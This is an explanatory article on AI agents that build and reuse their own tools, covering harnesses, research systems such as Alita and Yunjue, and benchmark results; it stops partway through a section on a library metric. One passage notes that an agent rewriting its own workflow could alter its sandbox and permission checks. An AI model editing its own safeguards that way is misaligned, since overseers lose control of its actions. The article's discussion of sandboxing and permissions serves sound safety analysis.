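# AI agents that build their own tools: how they work and how to evaluate them

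## What is an agent that builds its own tools?

An AI agent that builds its own tools is a language model, running in a loop, that writes new programs during a task and calls them as it would call programs its developers supplied. Developers of an ordinary agent decide in advance what it can do, such as search a database or send a message. A self-extending agent starts with very little, often only a web browser or a command line, and writes the other tools it needs. Researchers have built such systems since at least 2023, when Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saved working code for later use. By 2026, commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Microsoft's Copilot Studio let a model run commands on a computer, which is the main capability an agent needs to build tools.

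### The model, the loop and the tool call

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it keeps no memory between calls and cannot open a file or send an email. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), when someone asks such a model to do office work, it lists the steps and the user has to carry them out one by one.

A tool, which is a program that the model can call by name with arguments, takes over that part of the work. The developer describes each tool to the model in text, giving its name, its purpose and the arguments it accepts. To use one, the model writes a request in a set format, for instance the name "read_file" with the argument "contract.docx". Software around the model reads the request, runs the program, adds the result to the model's next input, and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches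 a limit. The programmer Willison (2025) summarizes this in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

The harness is the software around the model. It consists of the loop, the prompts, the tools, the memory and the limits on time or money. Some people call it the "scaffold" instead, but usage varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reports that some engineers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, while others use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense is more useful for testing because, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A score labeled with only the model's name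 therefore omits part of the system that produced it.

Most tools do one job. For example, "read_file" lets a model read files. A tool that executes whatever program the model writes also lets it rename files, count the words in them or send them to a web service, and the developer need not have foreseen any of these uses. An agent that can run code this way makes its own tool when it saves one of its programs under a name and calls it again. Such self-made tools are usually contrasted with predefined tools, which the developers supplied before the agent saw any task.

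Two standards for packaging such things come up often. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for describing and serving tools so that any compatible agent can call them. A tool server lists its tools and the arguments each one takes, and the harness sends it requests. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the fifth release of the specification and reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits. MCP is attractive for a self-extending agent because other agents can also use a script wrapped as an MCP tool.

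The other is the skill, a stored folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how skills load in stages. The model first sees only each skill's name and a short description. If a skill looks relevant, the model reads its main instruction file, then opens further files only as needed. Anthropic's skill for PDF documents keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file and includes a Python script that lists a form's fields. The model can run that script without reading either the script or the PDF into context, and the script works the same way every time. According to *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a tool performs one operation and returns, while a skill adds a condition for when it applies, a procedure that may run to many steps, and a rule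 for when to stop.

### An agent's state and how it changes

To say precisely what an agent changes when it extends itself, it helps to write down what it consists of. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, describe the agent's state at step t as four parts:

θₜ = (Mₜ, Cₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ)

M is the model, meaning its numerical parameters. C is memory in a wide sense: prompts, saved notes, worked examples, anything that reaches the model as text. T is the set of tools. W is the workflow, the program that controls which step follows which and what the agent has permission to do. Self-modification is then an update:

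θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

Here τ is the record of the task (what the agent saw and did) and r is the feedback, which may be a score, a written critique or what happened in the environment. The function f is whatever procedure turns the old state, the record and the feedback into a new state. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same equation and adds the objective of maximizing total performance over a sequence of tasks. This is why an agent may reasonably spend effort on a tool that the present task hardly needs.

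Saving a text-extraction script is a simple example of the update. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, Anthropic's Opus-4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a command line and a directory whose contents persisted between tasks. The prompt encouraged the agents to save reusable programs there. The tasks included 480 from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, where most jobs begin with a folder of documents. The agents wrote a general-purpose text extractor called "extract_text.py", and used a script of that name in 254 of 960 runs (480 tasks, two models). Suppose an agent writes this script while reviewing a contract. The record τ is the log of commands and their output, and the feedback r can simply be whether the script produced readable text. The update adds one entry to T, and the rest of the state need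 not change.

Lin and colleagues distinguish C from T by form. Text that shapes the model's reasoning belongs to C, and code that runs belongs to T. A note that some contracts are scans and need text recognition first would go into C, and the script that performs the recognition would go into T. A skill that bundles the note with the script belongs to both, which is one reason published systems are hard to sort into "memory" and "tool" systems.

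### Three lifetimes

The agent can discard extract_text.py when the contract review ends. Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2025, works mostly in this way. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as starting with a bare command line, writing its own utilities for editing or searching code while it fixes a bug, and reusing them mainly in later steps of the same fix. Whether this counts as self-modification depends on the definition. Lin and colleagues require a change to outlast the session, so these utilities would not count. Gao and colleagues also require a persistent effect, but their survey includes adaptation within a single task. They treat full autonomy as a goal that most current systems have not reached.

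Alternatively, the agent keeps the script in a tool library, as Mak and colleagues encouraged theirs to do. The agent's own program stays the same, but it starts the next task with an extra tool. Any mistakes in the script also carry over. If extract_text.py silently drops footnotes, they will be missing from every later task that relies on it, including tasks where the footnotes contain the answer.

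The longest-lasting change is to the agent's own program, the W in the equation. An agent might edit its harness so that the text extractor runs on every file before the model sees the task, or so that the loop allows twice as many steps. Gödel Agent, a research system that Lin and colleagues cite, rewrites its own decision-making code in this way. Lin and colleagues separate such changes from tool-making. The distinction matters because a new tool extends what the agent can do within a framework, whereas a change to W alters the framework itself. That may include the sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which code runs) and the permission checks, so safeguards written into the harness work only as long as the agent leaves them unchanged. The agent may also rewrite the update rule f.

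### How minimal is a minimal toolset?

Developers of self-extending agents often advertise a minimal set of predefined tools, but the phrase deserves some suspicion because agents that can do much the same things may be counted as having nine tools, one or none. *GenericAgent* (2026) presents an agent with nine basic tools, but says that the one that runs code could in theory accomplish any task and that the other eight are not meant to add capabilities. SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, compares language models using a simple agent that has only a command line. The command line could be counted as one tool, but the SWE-bench website describes this arrangement as having "no tools".

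A command line counts as one tool, but an agent can use it to run every program on the machine and, with internet access, can usually download and install others. The model already knows how to use many of these programs from its training. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (Malik, Talasu et al., 2026) notes that training data contain millions of examples of shell commands, whereas a model has to read the description of an unfamiliar MCP tool before it can call it. A "minimal" agent therefore still relies on much of the engineering it appears to do without, because that engineering is now in the operating system and the model's training.

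Experiments bear this out. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested agents on three business platforms: ServiceNow (IT support), GitLab (software development) and ERPNext (company records). One agent had a ready-made set of MCP tools for the platform. Another had a terminal, meaning a command line and a file system, and wrote its own requests to the platform's programming interface (API). These are the success rates with GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of four models in the study:

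| Platform | Number of MCP tools | Success with MCP tools | Success with a terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 18.5% | 77.0% |
| GitLab | 81 | 47.9% | 71.3% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 62.8% | 70.0% |

The agent with seven tools came closest to the terminal agent, and the agent with 83 did worst. The tasks differ between platforms, so the table alone can't prove that the number of tools is irrelevant. Bechard and colleagues got closer to the cause by giving an agent one generic tool that could send any request to the platform. That agent closed nearly the whole gap. ERPNext's seven tools are similarly generic, since they create, read, update and delete records of any type, while many of ServiceNow's 83 each cover one narrow operation.

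Mak and colleagues tested the same question differently, using an interface called programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes programs that can act on the world only through a fixed catalogue of tools. If writing code were the source of the advantage, this interface should have done about as well as a command line. It scored 21.2 percentage points lower than the command line on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software firm, and 7.7 points lower on APEX-Agents. The advantage seems to depend more on what the code can reach than on the ability to write it. Some of the loss may come from a clumsy interface, though, because only 65% of the restricted programs on TheAgentCompany ran successfully, against 92% of calls to the command line.

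An agent can't do everything from a command line, either. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, which depends on browser cookies. Bechard and colleagues' terminal agent found what looked like the right address and got a reply indicating success, but nothing had changed. A browser agent switched users in two clicks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 330 ServiceNow tasks, the terminal agent solved 55 that the browser agent did not, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent did not.

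Anyone comparing two "minimal" agents therefore needs to know which programs are on the machine, which networks and accounts the agent can use, and what the sandbox forbids. In Mak and colleagues' APEX-Agents runs, for example, the shell restricted access to files, hid environment variables (where programs often keep passwords) and capped execution. That shell counts as one tool, but so would a shell with open internet access and an administrator's password.

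### Large fixed toolkits: the case against and the case for

The most obvious complaint about predefined toolkits is that they are incomplete, since nobody can list in advance every operation that real work will need. Bechard and colleagues give the example of ordering an iPad through a company catalogue. The agent with MCP tools found the item but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket instead and failed the task. The terminal agent formatted its request incorrectly and tried addresses that did not exist, but it placed the order after writing the request to a temporary file and trying other addresses.

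Developers who fix an agent's tools in advance also tend to fix how the agent can combine them, so they don't plan for tasks that need an unusual combination. When Bechard and colleagues looked only at tasks that every type of agent could in principle complete, the agents with MCP tools still did worse, because the tools limited which fields an agent could set and which searches it could express. A useful program may also be written in a different language from the agent's framework or need different supporting software, so someone has to build an adapter before the agent can call it.

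Large toolkits also take up context, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once, though this is less of a problem than it used to be. Malik and colleagues estimate that a server with 80 tools uses about 55,000 tokens (word fragments) on descriptions before the agent does any work. If the server shows the model only two tools at first, for looking up and calling the others, that initial use falls to around 170 tokens.

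An agent can score higher with only a command line than with tools that researchers built for the tasks. Mak and colleagues wrote 60 tools for the services in TheAgentCompany, and Opus-4.8 scored 44.9% with them and 69.4% with a command line alone. On APEX-Agents, it scored 41.1% with 20 tools and 48.5% with a command line alone. The interface made the least difference in corporate law, perhaps because the hard part there is the legal reasoning.

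The best argument for fixed toolkits is control, which these numbers don't measure. A developer can test a predefined tool before release and knows what it will return. Malik and colleagues add that a tool server can grant permissions by tool and by user, keep passwords away from the model, and log who did what. For example, an agent asked to list European customers could also delete the table if it connects to the database from a command line with an administrator's password. A read-only query tool would let it retrieve the list without being able to delete anything, whatever it writes.

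Their paper is a conceptual analysis, and its comparison is somewhat unfair because it assumes an unrestricted shell on the host machine. Operators can put a shell in a sandbox, and a database administrator can issue a read-only account. Even with these restrictions, a tool server offers more specific control. A sandbox controls files, processes and network connections, while a tool server can recognise "refund this customer" as an action and block it, cap the amount or require human approval first. Mak and colleagues, who also work mostly at Microsoft, reach a similar view even though their results favour the shell. They recommend the command line where operators can isolate it, and programs that use a fixed catalogue of tools where security or compliance rules require one.

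Lin and colleagues make the related point that a security team can list and check a static agent's fixed set of interfaces, while a self-extending agent's set keeps growing. This is true if the agent's predefined tools are narrow, but an agent with a general command line has no short list to check even before it saves its first tool.

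## How does the agent turn a task into a new tool?

An agent with a command line can write a program at any step. To turn programs into reusable tools, the system also needs a way to decide when a new program is worth writing, what it should do, and whether it works well enough to use again. In 2023, researchers built most of these decisions into the harness, which prompted the model to write a tool at a fixed point. Later systems leave more of these decisions to the model, so they depend more on how well the model can identify what it can't do.

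### Two designs from 2023

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divided the work into three roles. GPT-4 made the tools, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was cheaper, used them. A dispatcher, also running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, matched each incoming request to an existing tool or flagged it as a new kind of task.

The tool maker starts with three solved examples of a task, such as finding a meeting time that suits everyone, and writes a Python function that solves all three. If the function crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to three times. It then writes tests based on three more solved examples. The tests check the function and show how to turn an English question into a call with the right arguments. The cheap model receives the function and these sample calls as its prompt. For the meeting task, GPT-4 wrote a function that finds where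 time intervals overlap, so GPT-3.5 Turbo only had to copy out each person's free hours. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 18.9% to 100%.

The saving depends on how often the same kind of question comes up. If C is the cost of one GPT-4 call and c the cost of one GPT-3.5 Turbo call, answering n questions with GPT-4 costs on the order of nC. Making a tool once and using it n times costs on the order of nc + C. Cai and colleagues put C at more than 15 times c. These formulas leave out how many calls each stage takes, which matters when n is small. Suppose that making a tool takes six GPT-4 calls and that each question then needs two cheap calls, one for the dispatcher and one for the tool user. With C at exactly 15c and all calls equally long, the totals, measured in cheap calls, are:

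| Questions of the same kind | GPT-4 answers every question | GPT-4 makes a tool and GPT-3.5 Turbo uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 92 |
| 6 | 90 | 102 |
| 7 | 105 | 104 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 290 |

Using the tool costs about six times as much as answering directly for one question, but about a fifth as much for a hundred. In practice the tool would take longer to pay for itself, because the system first needs six solved examples, which GPT-4 or a person must answer at full price. GPT-4 produced a working tool in only three of five attempts for the meeting task, and GPT-3.5 Turbo failed all five. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed as a tool maker mainly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen.

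The dispatcher chose the right existing tool 95% of the time and correctly judged whether a request needed a new tool 96% of the time. But Cai and colleagues drew the requests from a handful of clearly different tasks, such as sorting words and matching brackets. Office requests are harder to tell apart, and the researchers noted a lack of good datasets of everyday requests.

*CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023) separates designing a tool from applying it. For a problem that asks for the sum of three unknowns, the model first writes a function that can solve any system of three equations, so it can ignore the particular numbers at this stage. In response to a separate prompt, it then writes code that calls the function with the numbers from the problem and adds up the results. An interpreter runs the code. If there is an error, the model receives the error message and corrects the function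 or the call.

Writing the function and the call to it separately helped a little. On MATH, a set of competition problems, ChatGPT answered 53.9% correctly when it wrote one ordinary program per problem and could correct its errors. It reached 57.2% when it wrote a function and the call together, and 59.7% when it wrote them separately. On TabMWP, a set of word problems about tables, separation raised accuracy from 93.5% to 94.7% when the model also wrote out its reasoning, but lowered it from 91.6% to 90.5% when it did not. Including examples of tools in the prompt made a larger difference. Without them, accuracy on MATH fell from 59.7% to 54.9%.

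Cai and colleagues' system builds a tool once enough similar requests have arrived, and CREATOR builds one for every problem. Neither system prompts the model to identify what it can't do.

### Alita builds tools from open-source code

Alita, a general-purpose agent from May 2025, does ask. It led the ranking on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, with 75.15% correct on the first attempt using Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Suppose someone gives it a folder of scanned contracts and asks for each one's termination date. Alita would proceed roughly as follows:

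1. A manager agent sends the task and a description of Alita's current abilities to a module called MCP Brainstorming. This module is a prompt that asks a language model whether those abilities are enough and, if not, what tool would fill the gap. Here the model should notice that Alita cannot read text in images.
2. A web agent searches Google and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for something suitable. It might return a link to a text-recognition library.
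3. A script generator takes the outline of the tool and the link, and writes a script that uses the library. It also writes one script that installs the necessary software and another that cleans up afterwards.
4. Alita reads the library's instructions and list of required software, then creates a new Conda environment, which is a separate set of installed packages. This lets two tools use conflicting versions of the same package, although it does little to restrict what either tool can do on the machine.
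5. Alita runs the script. If the script fails, the model reads the error and rewrites it. If the installation fails, Alita tries less strict version requirements or a smaller set of packages. If that fails too, it discards the tool and logs the failure.
6. If the script produces the expected result, Alita wraps it as an MCP tool and stores it in a collection called the MCP Box.

Searching for existing code saves the model from having to write something as complicated as text recognition. If the borrowed program is not in Python, the MCP wrapper acts as an adapter. The last step is the least certain because Alita has no list of correct termination dates to check its results against. A script could skip a few blurred pages and still produce what looks like the expected result. Testing was easier for Cai and colleagues' tool maker, which could try its functions on questions with known answers.

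Alita's developers describe it as having one core capability, the web agent, together with some general-purpose modules. These are the tools they supplied:

| Part of Alita | Predefined tools |
|---|---|
| Manager agent | MCP Brainstorming, ScriptGeneratingTool, CodeRunningTool |
| Web agent | SimpleTextBrowser, VisitTool, PageUpTool, PageDownTool, GoogleSearchTool, GithubSearchTool |
| Environment planner | TextInspectorTool |

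That makes ten named tools. The claim of a single core capability is defensible if the web agent counts as one capability and the modules don't count, but it understates how much the developers built. They started from an existing agent, Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, removed many of its tools and added components for making new ones. Most of the tools in the table find, write or run other programs, so Alita does have few tools for particular kinds of task. Its developers still decided in advance that it would look for gaps before it starts, search GitHub for code and try certain repairs when an installation fails.

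### Live-SWE-agent gets a reminder after each step

*LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a small addition to mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent of about 100 lines that can only run commands in bash, a widely used command-line program. Mini-SWE-agent receives a project's code and a description of a bug, runs one command at a time and submits a fix when it has finished. Xia and colleagues kept this loop and added instructions for making tools to the opening prompt, and a short reminder to the output of each command.

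The agent gets a reminder to look back over its work and decide whether a new tool would help. According to the reminder, a tool may be worth making even if basic commands can do the same job. If a command prints 10,000 characters or more, the agent gets a shortened version of the output and different advice, which includes writing a tool that shows fewer lines at a time. Tools in this system are saved Python scripts and don't need to be registered separately.

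One of the agent's tools edits files. Programmers often use a command called sed to replace text, but sed gives no warning when it can't find the old text. Suppose the agent wants to change "timeout = 30" to "timeout = 60", but the file contains "timeout=30", without the spaces. The command changes nothing, prints nothing and returns a success code. The agent may then run its tests, see the same failure and wrongly conclude that the timeout wasn't the cause. The agent's own edit tool checks for the old text first and prints a warning if it isn't there, so the agent can correct the spacing and try again.

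The edit tool is useful, but the agent didn't have to work out that it needed one, because the developers had already identified the gap. In the opening prompt, they tell it to create at least a simple edit tool instead of editing with bash commands, and to give its tools informative output or error messages. This advice is valuable because sed fails silently, so the agent has little reason to suspect it.

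Other tools depend more on the agent's own judgment. While working on Open Library, software for cataloging books, the agent wrote a script that reads MARC files, a format libraries use for catalog records. Some of these files are binary, so a person or a model can't read them as plain text. The script prints details of a record, including its languages, or "NOT FOUND" if it has none. The agent could then look at the records that the project used as test cases. The script is short because it calls Open Library's own code to read the files. It therefore shows how the software interprets a record, but a bug in that code would also affect the script's output.

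Xia and colleagues use this example to explain why the agent doesn't make all its tools at the beginning. The bug's description did not make it obvious that a MARC reader would help, and a large set of unnecessary tools could distract the agent. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) reports later evidence that fits this explanation, from an agent that used GPT-6-Luna to answer questions from a network of linked facts stored as files. Python programs made up 8.2% of the agent's calls in the second fifth of a run, when it was mostly searching, and 83.3% in the last fifth. Some of these programs probably just calculated the final answer, so the figures are only indirect evidence about when agents make tools.

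### Can a model tell what it is unable to do?

Alita and Live-SWE-agent can only fill a gap if the model notices it. Alita has to judge what it lacks from a description of itself, before it has tried anything. Its developers added MCP Brainstorming because language models tend to be overconfident, but a language model also does the brainstorming. If that model wrongly decides that Alita can already read scanned contracts, Alita may never look for a text-recognition library.

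Live-SWE-agent has better evidence because it gets the results of its commands. A crash or a page of unreadable characters suggests it needs another tool, but an incomplete result that looks normal doesn't. Some models also use the evidence poorly. GPT-5-Nano, a small model, failed to understand the purpose of making tools, often got stuck in a loop, and solved fewer problems than it did with bash alone.

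*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes UCT, a system that partly automates the decision to build a tool. When the model requests a tool, UCT searches its library. If it finds no match, it sends a description of the problem to a separate loop, which keeps the details of programming and debugging out of the main task. In that loop, the model writes the tool and a test script, the system runs the tests in a sandbox, and a second model reviews the code. UCT adds the tool to its library only if it passes both the tests and the review. A failed search reliably starts the building process, but the model still has to request a tool first, and it won't do so if it gets a calculation wrong in its own text without recognizing that it needed a calculator.

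Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, measured how well models judge whether they need tools. They tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. Of these, 310 required tools throughout, 398 required none (for example, translating or summarizing a text), and 368 were a mixture. Each model faced the tasks in two ways. In one test it only named the tools it would need. In the other it tried to solve the task, and the researchers recorded which tools it called. They scored both with the same formula:

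J(X, T) = |X ∩ T| / |X ∪ T|

X is the set of tools that the model named or called, and T is the set that the task requires. The score is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either set, and it is 1 if both sets are empty. For example, the question "What is the capital of France, and what is the weather there today?" requires only a weather tool, so a model that also calls a search engine scores 1/2. If a task requires no tools, a single call makes the score 0.

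The table gives average scores for five of the models, as percentages:

| Model | Naming tools when the task requires them | Naming no tools when none are required | Calling no tools when none are required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97 | 94 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 68 | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98 | 37 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 98 | 45 | 14 |
| Qwen3-235B without reasoning | 99 | 8 | 45 |

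All 18 models scored at least 96% at naming tools for tasks that required them, but only GPT-5 also did well on tasks that required none. Qwen3-235B named at least one unnecessary tool in 92% of those, so its 99% on tasks that required tools may mostly reflect a habit of saying that it needs tools rather than knowledge of when it needs them. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, because Li and colleagues also used it to generate and carry out tasks while building the benchmark. They acknowledge that this could have affected its score.

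Models also called tools after correctly judging that they didn't need any. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning did this in 42% of the tasks that required none. It still got 96% of these tasks right, so the extra calls did little visible harm to its answers, but they took time and money. An agent that makes tools could waste more of both, because it might write, test and repair a program that it doesn't need.

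For such an agent, the more serious mistake is to overlook a missing tool and give a wrong answer. The benchmark provides less evidence about this, because Li and colleagues gave the models a list that contained the tools each task required. A model could do well by choosing from the list, whereas Alita and Live-SWE-agent need to recognize when the right tool doesn't exist yet. One way to test this would be to remove a required tool from the list and see whether the model asks for it, writes it or carries on without it.

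Besides writing better prompts, developers may be able to improve these decisions by using the model's internal activity. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can predict from this activity whether a task requires a tool, even when the model doesn't act accordingly. Using the prediction to write the beginning of the model's response balanced accuracy and efficiency better than asking the model to decide, with or without reasoning first. This method requires access to the model's internal activity. Like the benchmark, the classifier detects whether a task requires a tool, not whether the tool is missing.

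### Do agents in late 2026 still need prompting?

Strong models in late 2026 often write programs when they have a command line and somewhere to save files, but it is less clear whether they make reusable tools without encouragement. In November 2025, Xia and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no tools without their instructions, an average of 2.92 per problem with the opening instructions, and 3.28 when they added the reminder after each command. The zero depends on what they counted as a tool, though, since the original prompt already recommended writing a script to reproduce the bug.

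*CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a command line and tested it on 105 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long tasks on a desktop computer. The agent saved at least one program in 89 of them. For one task, the agent had to find a person's 2024 medical records among the files on the desktop. It wrote a program that combined the image files into one large picture so it could view them together instead of opening each one.

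Lu and colleagues call this behavior emergent, meaning that the agent was not specifically trained or instructed to do it. This is accurate only if the agent's usual prompt did not suggest making tools. The agent created 776 files and ran 192 of them (24.7%) more than once, which is less reuse than the headline figure might suggest. The rest were closer to disposable scripts than to tools.

The agent in *Knowledge Graphs as Files* wrote an average of four programs per question, and 75% of its programs searched every item in the network. So it may often have rewritten the same operation instead of saving a general version to reuse.

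Mak and colleagues' experiments, from September 2026, show how many tools agents make when the prompt encourages them to but does not require it:

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Tools made by Opus-4.8 | Tools made by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | 174 | 21 | 12 |
| APEX-Agents | 480 | 32 | 10 |

This comes to one new tool for every 8 to 48 tasks, which suggests that Mak and colleagues' agents seldom saved a new tool, even though they wrote code constantly. Saving few tools isn't necessarily bad, because a general tool can serve many tasks, and GPT-5.5 used all ten of its APEX-Agents tools in later tasks. But developers who want a library of tools probably still need to ask for one and explain what is worth saving.

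Researchers could also train the model to make better tools. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) criticizes earlier systems, including Cai and colleagues', for relying on prompts and leaving the quality of the tools largely to chance. Its method trains a model to create and use tools together, on 13 categories of tasks. During training, the researchers try each new tool on up to 16 questions that the model did not see when it wrote the tool, and another language model scores the tool's quality. Testing on unseen questions addresses the problem Cai and colleagues found in 2023, when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote functions that worked only on its examples.

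## What does the agent keep from one task to the next?

An agent that saves its tools has more of them available for each new task, but also more to search through. Suppose an agent reviews contracts for a month and saves every script that seems useful. It may end up with "extract_text.py", "read_contract.py" and "pdf_to_text.py", which all do the same job. These duplicates waste context if the harness describes every tool to the model. If the harness shows only the closest matches, the duplicates can crowd out another tool that the task needs. They may also give different results, for example if one drops footnotes. The agent's answer then depends on which script it picks, and the faulty script can stay in the library for a long time because it never crashes.

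Researchers have tried merging duplicate tools, deleting tools that agents rarely use, and testing tools before storing them. Some have gone further and let an agent change its whole program, so that it keeps a complete new version of itself.

### Early tool libraries

Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, stored a program only after checking that it had worked. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), which extends Voyager, one agent chose the next task based on the character's surroundings and inventory, another wrote JavaScript code to carry it out, and a critic agent checked the result. If the attempt failed, the critic gave feedback for another try.

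According to *EvoSkill* (2026), Voyager kept its successful programs in a vector database and retrieved them by similarity of meaning. Such a database represents texts as lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, so a search for "craft a stone pickaxe" could return a program for crafting a wooden one. *Voyager* (2023) compares the system with five earlier Minecraft agents, none of which built its own skill library. Minecraft also made the critic's job fairly easy, because the inventory shows whether the character has a pickaxe, while a contract has no similar indicator that a footnote is missing.

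*CRAFT* (2023) put more work into building the library and searching it. GPT-4 solved a set of training problems, and the system kept the correct solutions, rewrote them as general functions and removed duplicates. For a new problem, the model generated names and descriptions of functions that might help, and the system searched for tools that matched those or the problem itself. Building the library this way requires training problems with known answers, which an agent doing office work seldom has.

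*TroVE* (2024) did not use known answers. For each problem, the model tried using an existing function, writing a new one, and solving the problem without either. The system preferred the most common answer and periodically deleted functions that the model had rarely used. This pruning keeps the library small, but it can delete a correct tool for an unusual file format and keep a faulty tool that the agent uses every day. A later comparison that gave TroVE and another system equal computation also cast doubt on how much TroVE's toolbox had helped with mathematics.

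### Yunjue Agent merges similar tools

*Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose agent that starts with an empty toolset and builds a library as it answers questions. A manager agent selects existing tools for each question and requests any that are missing. A tool developer writes the new tools in Python, and an executor then works on the question. If the executor finds it needs another tool, such as a parser for an unfamiliar file, it stops and requests one from the manager. The tool developer runs on OpenAI's Codex, and the other agents run on Gemini 3 Pro.

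The system works on 16 questions at a time, and all 16 runs start with the same library. This saves time but creates duplicates, since several runs may each write a web search tool. After each batch, a model called the Aggregator groups similar tools, and another called the Merger combines each group into one tool. Two tools go in the same group if a single function could do both jobs with different arguments, without switching to a different method. For example, "search_web" and "web_query_tool" form a group, while a tool for uploading files and one for downloading them stay separate.

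Batch size mostly affects speed. In a test on 200 questions with GPT-5, the system took 2,006 minutes with batches of two and 220 minutes with batches of 16. Accuracy ranged from 47.5% to 51.5%, with no clear trend, and the libraries ended up similar in size.

Merging can also introduce mistakes. The Aggregator judges tools by their names, descriptions and inputs, so it can't detect that one of two "PDF readers" drops footnotes. The Merger reads the code, but its prompt instructs it both to preserve everything the tools can do and to avoid excessive handling of errors and unusual cases. If only one of the original tools has special code for footnotes, the Merger might leave that code out as unnecessary. The published algorithm stores the merged tool without running it first.

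Li and colleagues argue that tools are a good starting point for self-improvement because a program either succeeds or produces an error, which lets the agent correct itself without knowing the right answer. This works when a tool crashes. In one of their examples, a PDF reader fails, and the agent notices and finds another way to answer the question. But the script that drops footnotes would count as a success because it runs without an error.

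### How Yunjue's library grew

On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the agent made 97 tools, or about one for every 26 questions. It added tools more slowly as the library grew, then sped up again between questions 2,000 and 2,400, when the subject shifted from mostly mathematics to social sciences and other fields. A library that has stopped growing may therefore cover only the kinds of questions the agent has seen so far.

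The agent's most frequently used tools included "web_search", "fetch_text_url" and "evaluate_expression_math". Li and colleagues describe this as the spontaneous emergence of basic functions, but their prompts suggested these tools. The manager's instructions give "web_search" and "fetch_web_text" as examples, and require a search tool and a page-reading tool for any task that uses the network. They also recommend a general calculator, "eval_math_expression", and tell the manager to prefer "image_text_query" for images, a tool the developers appear to have supplied. The agent wrote working versions of the basic tools, but it didn't have to work out that it needed them.

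To find out whether the library was useful elsewhere, Li and colleagues ran the agent on four more benchmarks, once with an empty toolset and once starting with the tools from HLE:

| Benchmark | Questions | New tools, starting empty | New tools, starting with the HLE library | Accuracy, starting empty | Accuracy, starting with the HLE library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA (web research) | 900 | 34 | 23 | 73.5% | 74.6% |
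| FinSearchComp (financial research) | 391 | 18 | 8 | 65.0% | 65.4% |
| xbench-ScienceQA (science, in Chinese) | 100 | 13 | 0 | 76.5% | 80.2% |
| xbench-DeepSearch (web research, in Chinese) | 100 | 16 | 0 | 59.7% | 60.6% |

The main benefit was that the agent made fewer tools. Over the whole sequence of benchmarks, it made 128 for 3,991 questions, compared with 178 when it started with an empty library each time. Accuracy rose by about one point or less on three of the benchmarks, and the largest gain, 3.7 points on xbench-ScienceQA, amounts to about four questions. The agent appears to have worked through the benchmarks in order and kept adding to its library, so on the two Chinese benchmarks it may have used tools from DeepSearchQA and FinSearchComp as well as HLE.

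Another table in the same paper lists 16 tools for Gemini 3 Pro on DeepSearchQA, not 34. The larger number is probably correct, because the paper also reports a 32% reduction to 23 tools, and 23 is 32% less than 34. The count for xbench-DeepSearch is also 16, so someone may have copied the wrong row. GPT-5 made 75 tools on DeepSearchQA, which is about twice as many as Gemini 3 Pro if the correct count is 34, but nearly five times as many if it is 16.

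### A falling loss does not mean the tools work

Li and colleagues also propose a way to monitor whether the library is close to complete. They call it evolutionary generality loss and compare it to the training loss of a machine learning model:

Lₜ = Cₜ / Uₜ

C is the number of tools the agent has created up to step t, and U is the number of times it has called a tool. Suppose that after 100 questions the agent has created 20 tools and made 400 calls. The loss is 20/400 = 0.05. Over the next 100 questions it creates five more tools and makes 500 more calls, so the loss falls to 25/900, or about 0.028.

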